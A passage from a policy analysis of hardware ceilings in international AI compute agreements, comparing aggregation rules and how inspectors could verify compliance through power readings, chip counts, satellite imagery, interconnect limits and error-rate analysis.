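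Outer ceilings also slow down a party that decides to break the agreement. A training run might take 90 days on a fleet exactly at every ordinary ceiling. Without outer ceilings, a fleet at 0.9 times the ceiling for links and 10 times the ceiling for everything else could install faster links and finish the same run in nine days. With outer ceilings set at 1.5 times the ordinary ones, the run would take at least 60 days, which gives other parties more time to notice and respond (own calculations, assuming the work speeds up in proportion to the hardware).

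The minimum adds very little to this combined rule, because it excludes only fleets with all four values above 1, or about 1 percent of the combinations that the outer ceilings allow. The equal-weight index excludes about 13 percent (own calculations, counting every combination equally). A fleet at 1.5 for arithmetic, memory and power and 1.0 for links would satisfy the minimum with ceilings, though its index would be 1.38. In practice the rule is close to conjunctive thresholds set 50 percent higher, so it has nearly the same problem with generalists.

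A more selective version would put outer ceilings only on inputs that take a long time to build, such as processors, and none on links. If the parties added only an arithmetic ceiling of 1.2, fleet C's operator would have to switch off a third of its chips, while fleet B would comply (own calculations). This ceiling adds just one number to the rule but leaves memory surpluses unlimited, so it suits an agreement focused mainly on training.

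Either version reduces gaming but makes the results depend more on the exact numbers chosen. Fleets B and C pass by a wide margin under the plain minimum, but with outer ceilings the result can depend on whether the ceiling is 1.5 or 1.75. With outer ceilings on every dimension, inspectors can no longer prove compliance from one reliable reading below 1, because they also have to check that the other three dimensions are within their ceilings. However, they can now prove a violation from a single reading above 1.5.

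## What can be verified by watching one dimension

A rule that makes it easy to prove a violation makes it hard to prove compliance, and vice versa. Under conjunctive thresholds, a single reading above 1 proves a violation, but inspectors need all four readings to prove compliance. Under the minimum-based cap, inspectors can prove compliance with one reading at or below 1, but must show that all four values exceed 1 to prove a violation.

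Under a weighted index, one reading proves a violation only if the value multiplied by its weight is above 1. With four equal weights, the value has to be above 4. To prove compliance, inspectors also need an upper bound on each of the other three dimensions.

### Power as the only reading

Suppose inspectors have a reliable reading of power and nothing else:

| Fleet | Power | Conjunctive rule | Equal-weight index | Minimum-based cap |
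|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | undecided | undecided | complies |
| B | 0.7 | undecided | undecided | complies |
| C | 1.2 | violates | undecided | undecided |

Fleet B breaches the conjunctive rule because of its memory bandwidth, which a power meter does not measure. Under the index, Fleet B's power adds 0.175, so it complies if its other three values total no more than 3.3. Fleet C's power adds 0.3, so it complies if its other three total no more than 2.8. The true totals, which the inspectors don't know, are 2.9 for Fleet B and 3.4 for Fleet C.

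The index does let inspectors combine partial evidence. If they could show that fleet B's arithmetic is at most 0.5, its memory at most 1.7 and its interconnect at most 1.0, they could clear the fleet without exact figures, because its index could not exceed 0.98. If they could show that fleet C's arithmetic is at least 1.7 and its memory at least 1.15, they would know its index is above 1 regardless of its interconnect (own calculations).

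The minimum-based cap appeals to governments that dislike inspections, because a party can show compliance by disclosing only its scarcest input and keeping the other three secret. The drawback is that inspectors would learn nothing about its idle surplus of those three. Under the conjunctive rule, showing that one input is within its limit does very little to establish compliance, though a rival can establish a violation by showing that any one input is over its limit.

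All these conclusions assume that the reading covers the party's whole fleet. If inspectors may have missed a site, a reading of 0.7 is only a lower bound and no longer proves compliance under any rule. Only 3,000 hidden H100s would bring Fleet B's power up to 1.0 (own calculation). A lower bound of 1.2 still proves a violation under the conjunctive rule, so incomplete inspections are more useful for detecting violations than for confirming compliance.

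### How far power limits computing

Inspectors mostly want to know how much a fleet can compute, and power sets an upper limit on that:

operations per second ≤ watts ÷ lowest energy per operation in joules

If the power ceiling is 7 megawatts, which is what 10,000 H100s draw counting only the chips, fleet B's reading of 0.7 is 4.9 megawatts. If all the fleet's chips are H100s, that much power supports at most 0.7 of the arithmetic ceiling.

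This limit holds only if inspectors know the lowest energy per operation that any of the party's chips can reach. With B200s, the same 4.9 megawatts would support 1.11 times the arithmetic ceiling. With an undisclosed chip twice as efficient as the H100, it would support 1.4 times the ceiling, double what the inspectors calculated (own calculations). The fleet would still pass the minimum-based cap, because power, one of the four dimensions, is at 0.7, but it could compute more than the parties meant to allow.

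A chip's rated energy per operation is not a safe minimum either, because chips usually perform more operations per joule when they run below top speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the same conversion from energy to operations as a way to estimate the total operations in a data centre, but warns that a chip's efficiency has a complex relationship with its power consumption. Chips also use power to move data and lose some through leakage. Inspectors who need only an upper limit on operations can cautiously assume that all the power goes into arithmetic, although this overstates what most fleets do.

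*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives a conservative upper limit of this kind for operators who try to hide computing, and tests it on NVIDIA A100s. The limit is tighter if inspectors have other information, such as the number format. Inspectors who don't know the format must assume the shortest one the chip supports, because that gives the highest count. Counting in TPP would remove most of this uncertainty. Uncertainty about secret chips would remain, because inspectors could not measure them directly as the researchers did with the A100.

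A power meter measures use, but the agreement caps capacity. An operator with 20,000 H100s could switch off 13,000 of them and show a reading of 0.7. Continuous metering would reveal when the operator switched them back on but would not prevent it. The capacity of a site's power supply is a better upper limit because operators can't expand it overnight.

A strict power limit can cap usable arithmetic speed under any aggregation rule. If the parties are confident that no chip is more than twice as efficient as the H100, and they add a separate limit of 3.5 megawatts, half the power ceiling, then no fleet can run above the arithmetic ceiling, however fast its memory and links are. A party could own more processors but could not power them all at full speed.

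This protection heavily restricts owners of older chips, who could run only 5,000 H100s. It also weakens quickly as chips become more efficient. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, cite an estimate that chips perform about 1.6 times as many operations per watt each year. The growth rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for speed and power imply about 1.5. At 1.6, the limit would have to fall to about 0.85 megawatts after three years to give the same protection, which is enough for only 1,200 H100s (own calculations).

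Power is a much looser limit on memory bandwidth. OpenAI's Jalapeño has the same power rating as the H100 but 4.6 times the memory bandwidth, so a fleet with a power value of 0.7 could have 3.2 times the memory ceiling. It also has about 1.7 times the H100's arithmetic speed at 8 bits, and the H20 has 1.75 times the H100's link speed per watt. If no chip did better than these figures, a reading of power capacity would prove compliance by itself at the following levels (own calculations):

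| Rule | Highest power value that proves compliance |
|---|---|
| Conjunctive thresholds | 0.22 |
| Equal-weight index | 0.44 |
| Minimum-based cap | 1.00 |

So one reading can show that a fleet complies even under the conjunctive rule, but only if the fleet has less than a quarter of the permitted power.

### How well inspectors can see each dimension

Scher and Thiergart estimate how feasible various observations are and how long they would take to develop. "High" feasibility means they know of no major technical hurdle, and "medium" means some innovation is needed, but probably less than what 200 experts could achieve in a year. They have low confidence in most of these estimates, and assume political support on the scale of the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

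| Observation | What it mainly reveals | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying and counting chips on site | all four dimensions | high | under 1 year |
| Satellite images | whether a site exists | high | under 1 year |
| Power grid analysis | power | medium | under 1 year |
| Comparing a site's expected and actual power | undeclared chips | medium | 1–2 years |
| Inspecting network equipment | interconnect | high | 1–2 years |
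| Link limits built into chips | interconnect | medium | 3–5 years |
| Tracking components | memory supply | medium | 1–3 years |

**Counting chips** is the most useful of these, because inspectors can use a chip's model to look up its arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, maximum link speed and power rating. If they know a party has 9,000 H100s and nothing else, they can judge compliance under all three rules. The ratings have to be correct, which is why the US rule of January 2026 requires laboratory tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

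Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips in detail. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests attaching tamper-resistant monitoring devices to AI chips and testing one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, this would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one.

The bigger problem is chips that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for. That is a hundred times the number of chips used to set the ceilings in these examples. Aarne and Petrie think a census could cover most chips, because a few multinational companies hold them,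 but that proving no government has a secret data centre would be very hard. A government could pressure companies to falsify their records.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect tracking to work for new chips, but tracking does not find chips that are already hidden when the agreement starts.

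**Imagery and facility power.** Large data centres can be identified in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for such a small building. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection limit of about 10 megawatts on a single analysis, in which a classifier found every site above that size and missed all four below it. They also warn that a party trying to avoid detection might hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

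Satellites would probably miss a site with only 1,000 H100s, which is a serious problem for small ceilings. A party allowed 10,000 H100s could spread them over ten such sites and then build ten more.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a constant load of 10 megawatts could also belong to a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital. Scher and Thiergart add that a party might generate its own power, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as usable today, but only for coarse detection.

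Even at a declared site, inspectors would find it hard to estimate the number of chips from power draw. Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1,300 watts each, compared with the 1,000 watts that Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s and the site draws 12 megawatts, the building might be fairly efficient compared with 1,300 watts per chip, or, at 1,000 watts per chip, it might contain 2,000 undeclared chips (own calculations). Scher and Thiergart warn that the comparison is even harder when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary processors.

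Scher and Thiergart propose limiting interconnect by dividing chips into "pods" of 128, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to the outside. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment and install cameras, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart calculate that conventional training of a language model with 405 billion parameters would need 131 gigabytes per second into and out of each pod, while answering questions in text would need only about 85 kilobytes per second. Even if better training methods reduced the traffic 10,000-fold, training would still need 13 megabytes per second.

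They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second as an illustration. The gap is so wide that inspectors would not have to measure traffic precisely. But loading the model onto a pod at that speed would take about 75 days, so operators would need occasional periods of fast traffic. Inspectors would have to confirm that these periods ended on time.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls link limits built into chips "speculative", while Scher and Thiergart give them a medium rating and expect them to take three to five years. The ratings differ partly because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adopts the more cautious rating whenever its sources differ, while Scher and Thiergart assume exceptional political support. The disagreement also reflects doubt about how long such limits would stay useful, since start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across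 continents at ordinary internet speeds. The two ratings are closer for limits on external network equipment, which both works predict will be feasible sooner.

A slow connection between pods would not by itself produce a low interconnect value under the definitions used so far, because each chip would still have fast links to others in its pod. For this inspection to clear a fleet under the minimum-based cap, the parties would have to define interconnect bandwidth as traffic between pods.

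Satellites and power meters can't measure memory bandwidth, so inspectors would have to rely on chip counts or the supply chain. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory in most leading AI chips. Inspectors at their factories could count the stacks and multiply by the rated bandwidth of each. The total would be an upper limit on new supply, but it would exclude ordinary DRAM and any high-bandwidth memory the companies had already sold.

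On-chip counters that inspectors could trust are years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years before enough chips have them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that opinions on hardware-based verification between states vary much more widely, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It also describes external meters for power and links, which could work on existing hardware but cannot show what the chips are calculating.

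### False accusations and missed violations

All these measurements will contain errors, mostly of unknown size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power consumption. A hypothetical error rate is still enough to compare the three rules.

Suppose inspectors test the four dimensions independently and each test is wrong 5 percent of the time. Under the conjunctive rule, a party that respects every ceiling passes only if all four tests are right, which has a probability of 0.95⁴, or 81.5 percent. Inspectors would therefore wrongly accuse it in 18.5 percent of rounds. With four rounds a year, it would have a 56 percent chance of at least one false accusation each year.

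The minimum-based cap has the opposite weakness. In 18.5 percent of rounds, inspectors would miss a party that exceeds all four ceilings, because one test that wrongly shows a value below 1 is enough to clear it. Both rules err less often when one dimension decides the case. The conjunctive rule would miss a party with a single breach about 4 percent of the time, and the minimum-based cap would wrongly accuse a party with a single value below 1 equally often (own calculations).

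Under an index, the size of each error matters too, because a reading that is too high can offset one that is too low. Take fleet A, at 0.9 on every dimension, and suppose that measured values scatter around the true ones in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.061. Each dimension then reads above 1 in 5 percent of rounds. Averaging four independent readings halves the scatter, so the equal-weight index exceeds 1 in only 0.05 percent of rounds. The table compares fleet A with a fleet at 1.1 on every dimension (own calculations):

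| Rule | Fleet A wrongly accused | Fleet at 1.1 missed |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive thresholds | 18.5% | 0.0006% |
| Equal-weight index | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Minimum-based cap | 0.0006% | 18.5% |

The index is the most accurate rule here, although unequal weights reduce its advantage. With weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, it would wrongly flag fleet A in about 0.3 percent of rounds, because an error in the arithmetic reading would count for half the total.

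The advantage disappears if the errors are not independent. If inspectors calculate all four values from one chip count, a miscount shifts them all in the same direction, and inspectors would accuse fleet A in the same 5 percent of rounds under all three rules. Counting chips, the best single observation, therefore removes most of the differences between the rules' error rates.

Deliberate tampering does not average out either. Fleet C's operator would have to falsify the arithmetic, memory and power readings to pass the conjunctive rule, but could pass the equal-weight index by lowering only the arithmetic reading from 1.8 to 1.2. An operator that exceeded all four ceilings could pass the minimum-based cap by falsifying any one reading, and would choose the meter easiest to tamper with.

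### Margins and repeated tests

Inspectors could avoid many false accusations by ignoring readings only slightly above the limit. The right margin depends on how close honest parties come to the limit, and NVIDIA's H20 suggests that builders will come very close. Without a margin, inspectors using the conjunctive rule would accuse a party that is exactly at every ceiling in 94 percent of rounds, because each reading is as likely to be above its ceiling as below it.

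With the same measurement scatter, inspectors would have to ignore readings up to 1.14 to reduce that rate to 5 percent. Under the equal-weight index, they would only have to ignore totals up to 1.05. Under the minimum-based cap, they would accuse such a party in only 6 percent of rounds, even without a margin (own calculations).

With the conjunctive limit at 1.14, more violators would escape. A party 10 percent over one ceiling and exactly at the other three would escape in about 70 percent of rounds. The parties could compensate by setting all the ceilings 12 percent lower, but honest parties would then have to give up hardware because of the inspectors' errors.

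Under the minimum-based cap, missed violations are the bigger problem, so inspectors would want a margin in the other direction. To catch a fleet at 1.1 on every dimension in 95 percent of rounds, they would have to accuse any party whose four readings were all above 0.96. A compliant party with a lowest value of 0.97 and much higher values on the other three dimensions would then be falsely accused in more than half of all rounds (own calculations).

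A margin also helps little against an unknown chip. A 14 percent allowance for measurement error does not cover a secret chip that performs twice as many operations per watt.

Repeating a test can be better than widening the margin. Suppose inspectors accuse a party under the conjunctive rule only if two independent tests both show the same dimension above its ceiling. If each test is wrong 5 percent of the time, the rate of false accusations falls from 18.5 percent to 1 percent, but the rate of missed single breaches rises from about 4 percent to about 10 percent (own calculations).

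The second test should use a different method, because repeating the first would repeat any bias in it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar check for the total computing used to train a model, which is estimated once from the hardware and once from the model's parameters. For a hardware cap, inspectors could compare the chip count with the power supply. If a site has enough power for 15,000 H100s and the operator declares 10,000, the inspectors have good reason to look inside.
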